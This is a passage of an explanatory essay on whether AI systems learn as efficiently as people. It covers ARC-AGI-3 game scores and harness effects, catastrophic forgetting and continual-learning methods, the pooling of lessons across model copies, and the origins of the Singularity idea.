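The networks learned about as much per image as the people did, unlike in the earlier seed-bank example, where a program needed 60,000 photographs and an assistant needed 30 grains. But the people learned differently. From the start, they classified new images almost as accurately as the training images, with an average gap of 0.2 percentage points. The networks did better on the training images first and caught up on new ones later, with average gaps of about 5 to 26 points.

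Huber and colleagues tested only 12 people. They excluded one who seemed to start with some knowledge of the categories and four who showed no clear learning. Excluding those four probably raised the human average. The networks also had an advantage, because the researchers scored them on their best round but scored people on their last. People also saw each image for only 0.3 seconds.

The experiment shows that a network with suitable earlier training can learn a new visual category from a few dozen images. It doesn't count the data used in the earlier training, so it can't show that networks need no more data than people over a lifetime. A task with three categories also provides little evidence about learning a language or a profession.

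### Giving a machine a child's data

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares children and language models with similar data rather than similar prior knowledge. It uses parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between 8 and 36 months of age, and GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard.

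Frank describes learning with an exponent, κ. When κ is 1, each hour of listening adds the same amount of evidence about a word, and when it is higher, later hours count for more. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child may pick up "ibex" after hearing it a handful of times. The children's κ averaged between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the group, while the models' stayed near 1.

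The models were also trained on speech to children, so the kind of text can't fully explain the difference. Frank offers two explanations. Children may use the words and grammar they already know to interpret new ones, which would support the argument from prior knowledge. Or their memory and processing speed may improve as their brains mature, in which case the learner is getting better. His data can't distinguish between these explanations. Parents' reports also reflect how well a child can pronounce words. GPT-2 is an old design, and newer models might behave differently.

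### Why inefficient learning can still pay

Neither side thinks that needing a lot of data makes AI uneconomic. Patel points out that a company can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, while each person must be taught separately. The LessWrong essay argues that models could replace many workers even if they always needed 100 times as much data. Patel says that for jobs that often involve unfamiliar problems, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve the problem of data efficiency. He leaves open whether AI systems that learn so inefficiently could solve it.

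The disadvantage matters most in work with few examples to learn from. A model can learn bookkeeping from millions of past accounts. But if a disease has only 50 recorded patients, a doctor has just those cases and whatever general medical knowledge applies to them, and a model would have to learn from the same 50 cases.

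## Comparing how many attempts an unfamiliar task takes

The best-known game-playing programs of the 2010s needed far more practice than people did. In 2015 DeepMind published a system that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days of continuous play, while the professional games tester used for comparison had practised for about two hours. With roughly 450 times as much practice, the system reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of the games. It also took longer than the tester in clock time, since training took days.

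AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess in less time than any person has, but it needed far more practice games. It overtook the leading chess program about four hours into its training. Thousands of chips played its 40 million practice games in nine hours, and a person playing ten games a day would need about 11,000 years to play that many.

Both programs had also practised the games DeepMind tested them on. To compare how people and machines handle an unfamiliar task, a test must use games that neither has seen and count every move from the first. The ARC Prize Foundation released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026.

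### How the games work

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

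The player first has to find out which object it controls and what each key does, then work out what ends the level and plan how to achieve it. In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to guess that the aim is to copy the pattern shown in the top left corner. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

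The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed. If one program could solve two games and was at most half as long as two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. Random play was supposed to finish a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though tutorial levels could be easier.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are private, harder, and deliberately unlike the public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 of them to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

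### What people did with the same games

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public in San Francisco (486 according to the technical report). Each person came for a 90-minute session and had one attempt at each game, though they could restart a level. They earned about $130 plus $5 for every game they solved. Staff asked them to stop after 20 minutes on a game and made them stop at 30. A typical successful attempt took eight minutes.

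ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game solved it. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved the easiest game, but only two of 14 solved one of the hardest. People would probably do worse on the private games.

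The players had one small advantage, because they attempted about nine games per session and knew the format well by the last one. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps its notes for only one game.

### How ARC Prize turns moves into a score

For each level that a model finishes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

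If the baseline is 10 actions and a model needs 100, it scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. If it needs 20, it scores 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises a model that tries everything until something works. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level has five times the weight of the first.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of about ten players, and a level score could not exceed 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in April. The baseline is now the median among the players who completed the level, because the second-best player had sometimes just been lucky. In at least one level, an early choice made blindly could rule out the shortest solution. ARC Prize also raised the cap on level scores to 115%, so that a good result on one level can make up for a poor one on another, but the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by about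 half a percentage point.

The higher cap makes a perfect score easier to misread. Suppose that in a five-level game a model takes twice the human number of actions on level 2 and earns the maximum on the others. Its score would have been 90% under the old cap, but under the new one the weighted average is 103%, which ARC Prize reports as 100%. ARC Prize has described 100% as matching or beating the human baseline on every level, but under its rules a model can score 100% without doing that.

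Calling the baseline "the median person" is also slightly wrong, because the baseline for a late level comes only from players who got that far. This makes it a tougher standard than the median of everyone who tried. It is also less certain, since it may depend on two or three people.

### Scores from March to November 2026

In March every leading model scored below 1%, and the squared formula can't be the only reason. ARC Prize stops a model when it has used about five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it finishes scores at least about 4%. Claude Opus 4.6, which led with 0.5%, must therefore have failed to finish levels carrying at least seven-eighths of the total weight.

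GPT-6 Astra's results in September depended on the harness. The table gives its scores on the private games with two kinds of harness. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, while a provider adapter uses the company's own features for managing a model's memory.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
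| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but that run probably used the adapter.

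ARC Prize reports that Astra, running with the adapter at the highest effort setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is strong evidence that a machine can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer attempts than people. The comparison also leaves out Astra's higher completion rate. Astra finished almost every private game, while the human players failed more than half of their attempts at the easier public ones.

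The standard-harness score is harder to interpret because very different results can produce it. A model would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or if it matched the baseline on levels worth 63% of the total weight and never finished the rest. ARC Prize's description of Astra fits the second case better. ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to solve the games would need many more moves than a person, but it found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

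Not every recent model has this ability. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on the games. The puzzles come with worked examples, but a player of the games has to gather evidence by acting.

### How earlier models failed to learn from their errors

In the spring, ARC Prize's staff reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using AI tools for the first pass and checking the findings by hand. Their report, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, says the models most often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. By its sixth move in the game cd82, Opus had seen one key rotate the container and another apply the paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

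Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 mistook one for Breakout, in which the player uses a bat and ball to knock down a wall, and wasted moves on ideas from Breakout. Background knowledge helps a player when it fits the game, but here it led the model to try the wrong experiments.

In another game, Opus drew the wrong lesson from winning a level. It finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The task was actually to match shapes and push them into place, but the level was easy enough to pass without understanding this. On the second level, Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. Opus knew that it had won but misjudged which part of its play was responsible, which is the credit assignment problem again, this time within a single session and without any change to the weights.

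Astra kept far more precise notes. It recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", lists which coloured mechanisms to lengthen or shorten, and in what order. In a separate experiment, researchers let Astra run its own code. It wrote a route-finding program for a maze, then added rules for fighting guards and predicting patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened next. A check like that could have shown that Opus's teleporting theory was wrong, because the theory would have predicted the wrong picture.

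The shorthand can't fully explain Astra's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had already written algebraic notes and equations for reflections in July, and it scored 30.2%. The recordings show what a model wrote down, which may be only part of why it succeeded.

### How much of the result belongs to the harness

In the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each move and carries forward only the notes it selected. OpenAI's adapter preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort without the adapter.

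OpenAI had complained about this before Astra's release. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of cd82 with the two features on, although no leading model had got past the first level in the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's new score of 38.3% with its official 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%.

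That comparison probably mixes scores from two sets of games. According to OpenAI's title, the score tripled, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, and 38.3% is about three times that. If OpenAI used the public games, which are easier, its result doesn't show that Sol beat Opus 5.

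Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded to OpenAI by ruling out any harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the company reports them and their cost. OpenAI's adapter meets that standard because, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it relies on documented features open to any developer.

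The adapter is also arguably fairer for comparing models with people, since people remember why they pressed the last key, but the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in two months.

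Scores from harnesses built for these games deserve more suspicion. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at zero on another game that the harness's designers hadn't seen. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program and test it. Their procedure reran any game with a score below 80 on a stronger model and kept the better result, whereas the people in ARC Prize's study had only one attempt.

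### Cost and thinking time

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus for a solution. At the 42% success rate on the public games, each solved game cost about $35, around a tenth of Astra's cost. The gap may be smaller on the private games, where people probably solve fewer.

ARC Prize also makes a far more lopsided comparison, using the electricity equivalent of a player's brain activity, which it estimates would cost 0.067 cents per game. That figure covers only energy, while the price of a commercial service also has to cover hardware and staff. The human fee is a better match for that price because customers pay both.

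*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score counts only moves, not thinking time. A model can therefore raise its score by thinking longer before it acts, while the human players had 20 to 30 minutes per game. Raising Astra's effort setting from medium to maximum in the standard harness lifted its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. It also cut the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, perhaps because better moves shortened the games.

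The claim that Astra learns these games faster than people is well supported if "faster" means in fewer attempts, but false if it means at lower cost. On clock time, ARC Prize reports only that runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times as fast as runs with the standard harness, so Astra's time can't be compared with the eight minutes a typical successful player takes.

### Practice on similar games

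A low number of moves shows fast learning only if the player didn't already know the rules. ARC Prize keeps its scored games private so that models can't memorise them, but a company could still train a model on thousands of similar games.

The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, by accident or on purpose. While solving one of them, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC's puzzles use that colour code, but the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

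Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, raises similar doubts. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have learned them from its attempts. It did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on that type of puzzle.

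Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one weak result could be an isolated lapse, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on a few of ARC Prize's games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by far less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. Neither side gave evidence about Astra, and Astra's score needs the same kind of check on private games in a different format.

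Results from the competition that ARC Prize runs on its other 55 private games are another reason for caution. Faisal reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.6% with an entry that can run offline. According to ARC Prize, an earlier Tufa Labs entry, which won a prize in June, used an open model with only 27 billion weights and let it write and run code. The team built its entries for this contest. If a specialised system can score that well, a high score doesn't by itself show general ability, although Astra earned its score without a harness made for these games.

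People bring prior experience too, and ARC Prize didn't limit its players to people who had never played a video game. The test compares two experienced learners on a new game, and most people also bring experience to a new task at work.

### Tasks with less predictable feedback

In ARC-AGI-3, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can learn what a key does there by pressing it once. In many real tasks, chance also affects the result. Suppose a shop wants to know whether a new web page raises the share of visitors who buy something from 50% to 60%. It would need to show each version to about 400 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and no learner, however clever, could do so reliably from two visitors. Halving the number of moves in a game like ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of how a model would do on such a task, where many of the attempts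 are needed because results vary by chance.

This is part of why ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI. Earlier in the year, it had cited the gap between people and models on these games as proof that AGI had not arrived. The two positions are consistent because its definition of AGI covers every skill a person can acquire. Failing at one kind of game therefore rules a system out, but succeeding at it doesn't test the other skills.

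Controlling a robot is a harder test of learning within a session. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid, with five practice runs per task to develop a strategy and save instructions. It then changed the room layout and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models steered through a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. Measuring learning directly would also require each model's score before practice and the results of people who had controlled the same robot for five runs.

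The surrounding software matters with real robots too. In a separate experiment, the group Robocurve asked Astra to use robotic arms to stand three bottles upright, which takes a person seconds. With the same model, new control tools raised its successes from five out of ten to ten out of ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4.

Feedback is even harder to use when it is an opinion about a whole project. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 to do their own research. They read the literature, wrote code and produced papers, but they kept pursuing weak ideas and struggled to act on reviewers' comments, and the reviewers rejected the papers. The experiment came before Astra's release, so newer models may do better, but an agent will still learn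 less from a rejected paper than from a key press that moves the wrong block.

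## Checking whether a lesson is kept and passed on

A model that works out the rules of a game in ARC-AGI-3 won't retain them the next day unless its harness has saved notes. Training the model on each lesson as it comes up could store the lesson in the weights, but this tends to damage what the weights already hold.

### Why new training erases old knowledge

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) define it as new learning that makes a network worse at older tasks. They contrast such networks with animals, which can learn new tasks without erasing what they already know. Researchers described the problem in small networks in 1989.

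Training a network on something new can undo what it learned before, even if the network has only two weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a shop's program estimates delivery times in days. It uses the first weight for every parcel and adds the second for foreign parcels. It first trains on foreign parcels, which take 6 days, and both weights settle at 3. Then it trains on domestic parcels, which take 1 day. Only the first weight affects those estimates, so training lowers it from 3 to 1. The program now estimates 1 + 3, or 4 days, for foreign parcels, although they still take 6.

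Weights of 1 and 5 would have been right for both kinds of parcel. Training didn't find them because the loss covered only domestic parcels. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes the same cause in large networks, where training on a new task changes the weights in whatever way lowers the new loss, and nothing in that loss protects performance on the old task. Freezing the weights would prevent the damage, but the network couldn't learn anything new.

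### Remedies and their costs

Each of these methods would change the shop's estimates in a different way:

| Method | Domestic (should be 1 day) | Foreign (should be 6 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Train on new data only | 1 | 4 |
| Replay old data with the new | 1 | 6 |
| Protect important weights | 2 | 5 |
| Freeze the old weights and add a new one | 1 | 6 |

Replay works well but takes a lot of computation. If a company retrained a model on 20 trillion old tokens to add 20 billion new ones, 99.9% of the computation would go to old material. Replaying only a sample takes less, but the model may forget whatever the sample leaves out.

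Protecting weights avoids the need to keep old data. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation, introduced by DeepMind in 2017. According to IBM, it slows changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The table assumes that the penalty for moving the first weight away from 3 is as strong as the penalty for a wrong domestic estimate. The weight then stops halfway, at 2, and both estimates are off by one day. A stronger penalty for moving the weight would make the foreign estimate more accurate and the domestic one less accurate.

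Adding parts to a model leaves its old weights unchanged. In the shop's case, a third weight of −2, used only for domestic parcels, corrects the estimate. Language models commonly use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares it to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. This works for small changes, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take far too many notes. The system also needs a way to select the right additions for each job.

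Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, updates different parts of a network at different rates. Fast parts handle the immediate context, slower parts hold more lasting patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. The prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard model of the kind behind today's chatbots. But Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results did not solve the problem of forgetting.

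The brain also combines fast and slow learning. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory doesn't automatically overwrite the others. The neocortex changes gradually, more like an artificial network. People still forget, but usually bit by bit.

In October 2026, two Google researchers described a method that copies this division more closely. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first holds new information in fast components. Then, in a "sleep" phase with no input, it moves that information into previously unused weights and trains on examples it generated itself. In one test, it learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages and kept almost all of its ability in the earlier ones, while a model trained the ordinary way forgot them.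 This is direct evidence against the view that forgetting is unavoidable, but Google has not said that any of its products use the method.

### What deployed models do instead

At the end of 2026, commercial systems generally keep a model's weights fixed between releases and make up for it in other ways:

- **Long contexts.** Several models can take in 1 million to 2 million tokens at once. But at 54 tokens a second, the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, an agent working without a break would fill a million-token window with its own writing in about five hours.
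- **Written notes.** An agent saves instructions or a summary to a file and reads it in the next session. It can lose anything the summary leaves out.
- **Stored memories.** A chatbot keeps facts about a user in a separate database and looks them up when they seem relevant.
- **Periodic retraining.** The company trains a new version, which may include lessons from the previous one, and releases it to everyone.

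The first three can make a system much more useful without changing GPT-5's zero for memory storage, because the graders switched such tools off.

Companies keep a model's weights fixed for reasons other than the risk that it will forget earlier learning. Transformer notes that if every conversation changed the model, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Goodhart adds that customers expect a system that worked yesterday to work today. Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a large model makes full use of its chips only when the same weights handle more than 2,400 requests at once. Running private weights for one person might therefore be 100 times less efficient.

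### A test for a kept lesson

A reader can check whether a system keeps lessons by correcting it once, starting a new session and seeing whether the error returns. Suppose a translator's AI assistant keeps rendering the German job title *Prokurist* as "prosecutor", when it means an employee authorised to sign for a company. The test has five steps:

1. Ask for the translation in several new sessions, to find out how often the error occurs.
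2. Correct it once and explain why it is wrong.
3. Ask again in several new sessions, with different sentences.
4. Ask about a related word, such as *Prokura*, the authority that a *Prokurist* holds.
5. Repeat the questions with the memory feature off, and from another person's account.

The first step matters because models vary from run to run. If the assistant made the error 60% of the time to begin with, it has a 40% chance of answering correctly in the next session even if it learned nothing. Five right answers in a row would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

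| Result after the correction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The error returns | The lesson was only in the old session's context |
| The error returns only with memory off | The system saved a note |
| *Prokurist* is right but *Prokura* is wrong | The system kept the answer without the reason |
| Both are right, even from another account | The company changed the model or its instructions, perhaps for unrelated reasons |

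A saved note is enough for the translator's purposes, but retrieving it is different from getting better at translating legal German. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes tests of whether a system can use a stored history from tests of whether experience has improved its later work.

### Benchmarks of learning from experience

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran systems through series of related tasks, once with their past experience and once starting afresh each time. They measured learning as

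normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40% without experience and 55% with it has improved by 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, which is a gain of 25%. Comparing its scores with and without experience separates what it learned from the ability it already had.

In one series, agents answered 40 questions about a database with confusing labels and scored higher if they needed fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so some of what the agents had learned was now wrong. Across all six subjects, the best average gain was 25.4%. Systems often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. They clearly learned from experience in sales forecasting but hardly at all in poker.

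The researchers conclude that keeping the whole history in context works better than using a memory system, but their results only partly support this. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history gained 20.1% and the memory system Mem0 gained 20.2%, while two other memory systems gained about 8%. The models date from the spring, so these figures may understate what the best systems can do now.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models in October. It has 120 tasks based on professional work. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The agents could keep notes and skills, but their weights stayed fixed. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

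Those scores alone give little evidence about whether the agent learned. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish all five in 24% of tasks and pass 46% of assignments, because assignments it doesn't reach count as failures. The real agent's scores are almost the same, so it may have learned nothing, or just enough to keep up with harder assignments. The only way to find out which is to compare it with the same agent without its notes.

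*AhaBench* (2026) keeps the final test the same and varies the experience before it. Some models did better after earlier experience, but every model lost much of its improvement when the researchers withdrew hints. A system that performs well while someone corrects it may therefore do much worse alone.

### Whether lessons have to reach the weights

The best-known argument that notes aren't enough is in Dwarkesh Patel's essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He imagines teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake and giving written advice to the next beginner. No beginner could play well just from reading the notes, however good they became. He thinks many job skills are similar. His video editors improved by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, and he couldn't get the same improvement from a model by rewriting its instructions.

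The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that notes can be much richer than Patel supposes. A system can have millions of tokens of examples and write itself new tools. Patel had complained that a coding agent undid an improvement because its summary left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reason beside the code, as programmers do for each other. This is a good answer for knowledge that people can put into words, which includes a lot of office work, but a weaker one for skills that even experts can't explain.

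Optimists also argue that a big enough context window could hold an employee's first six months. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, 1,000 working hours come to 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. That total is not far beyond the largest windows, but it leaves out everything the employee sees or thinks. Patel objects on Dwarkesh Podcast that a context can't keep growing as a system learns from more and more people. He also thinks compressing experience into weights helps a learner find general rules instead of remembering every detail.

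Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed want agents to learn continuously from their own experience instead of from human data. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always need updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from a method called continual backprop. Their company, Oak Lab, aims to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts of power, about as much as a brain uses. This goal isn't evidence that the method works at that scale.

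### The forecast for 2026

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, which others can check.

With less than four weeks of the year left, this looks wrong. In April, Demis Hassabis still listed continual learning as an unsolved problem, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. On 24 November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that current models still lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem but "can't be my video editor".

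Google's sleep method was one research advance. Another came in November, when a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that each session started again from the original weights, so the gains didn't carry over from one session to the next. A model can therefore change its own weights without learning continually.

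The forecast in Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, has held up better so far. He expected companies to release partial versions in 2026 and matching people to take another 5 to 10 years. His timetable for AI in general has since shortened, partly because he now expects automated AI research to speed up progress on everything else. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, but Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

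### Ten thousand copies of one learner

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has given probably the strongest reason to expect machines to learn faster than people. Identical copies of a model can each learn something different and pass it to the others by sharing the changes to their weights. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a teacher has to put a lesson into words and a student has to learn it again.

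In the simplest version, each copy works out how its own experience would change every weight, and a central program averages the changes. If three copies would change one weight by +0.8, +0.4 and −0.3, the program raises it by 0.3 in every copy. Companies already train large models this way, with many processors working on different data. AlphaZero also learned chess in hours by using all its practice games to train a single network.

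Suppose 10,000 copies work for an hour and pool everything they learn. Together they gain 10,000 hours of experience. If they need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing, they still gain the equivalent of 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or ten human hours, in one hour. The answer depends heavily on that ratio:

| Experience needed, compared with a person | Human-equivalent gain per hour |
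|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10 hours |
| 100,000 times | 6 minutes |
| 1,000,000 times | 36 seconds |

Patel puts the ratio during training at about a million. At that ratio, it would take about a million copies to keep pace with one person, but the ratio may be much lower for a trained model learning on the job.

Pooling helps most with rare events. If a fault turns up once in 1,000 hours of work, one engineer may wait six months to see it, while 10,000 copies of a model will together see it about ten times in their first hour. Patel argues that a model able to combine such lessons from every workplace would in effect be learning every job at once. He thinks it might become a superintelligence without better algorithms.

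### What limits the gain from copying

If 10,000 copies each spend an hour on a job, none of them sees how a decision turns out a month later. Their experiences also overlap. Patel expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next 1,000 to learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would see much that the others had missed.

Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, because they start with the same weights. If all of them misread a certain kind of contract, averaging their changes preserves the error. Statisticians can estimate how much shared error reduces the value of a large group. When *n* judges each make errors with a correlation of *r*, averaging their answers is only as good as averaging

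*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. For 10,000 copies with a correlation of just 0.01, that is about 99. Adding more copies could never raise it above 100. Feedback from outside, such as a client who rejects the contract, can correct a shared mistake, but only if it reaches the training program.

Models probably keep little of what they could learn from use. Patel says that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing goes on serving users, and that this work currently does almost nothing to improve the model. He regards this as a waste, since real use shows which mistakes a model makes and what organisations need. But a company can't train on all of it. Clients may refuse to share confidential work, some users would deliberately teach the model harmful things, and many conversations end without anyone saying whether the answer was right. Patel expects companies to offer discounts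 to customers who let models train on their sessions, or to withhold the best models from those who refuse.

Sharing lessons also gets harder once copies have learned separately. If one copy has adapted to a hospital and another to a shipping firm, their weights differ, and simply averaging those weights may produce a model that is worse at both jobs. Patel thinks merging such copies may be harder than updating one customer's version, though he expects researchers to solve the problem. For now, one customer's correction can usually reach the others only if the AI company includes it when training a later model.

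## Choosing a meaning of the Singularity

Some people who say that the Singularity has begun mean that AI systems are designing better successors, which will design better ones in turn. Thousands of copies of a model might do this if they could pool what they learned about AI research. Other people mean only that technology is changing very fast, or that nobody can predict what comes next. A listener has to settle on one of these meanings before looking for evidence.

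### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann* (1958), his obituary of a fellow mathematician who pioneered computing. In it, he recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

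Ulam described his conversation with von Neumann in a single sentence, without giving a date or mentioning intelligent machines. He didn't say which of them chose the word "singularity". Just before that sentence, he quoted von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. The sentence is about fast change, and anyone who cites it as an early forecast of superintelligence is reading a later idea into it.

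In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that outdoes every person at all intellectual work, would set off an intelligence explosion. He thought somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but didn't try to guess how later machines would work, because machines would design them. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't undermine his argument, which is about what would follow from such a machine whenever it arrives.

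Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its modern use. His website, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Minds more intelligent than people would cause it, and Vinge listed four ways they might arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

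Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches. In his view, von Neumann had meant ordinary progress when he spoke of a singularity. Vinge's own argument started from how fast problems can be solved. Natural selection has to try each solution in the real world, but people can try solutions in their heads, often thousands of times faster, and he expected machines to be faster still. But he doubted that speed alone would be enough, since a dog's mind might run for a thousand years without reaching one human insight.

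He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast still has four years to run.

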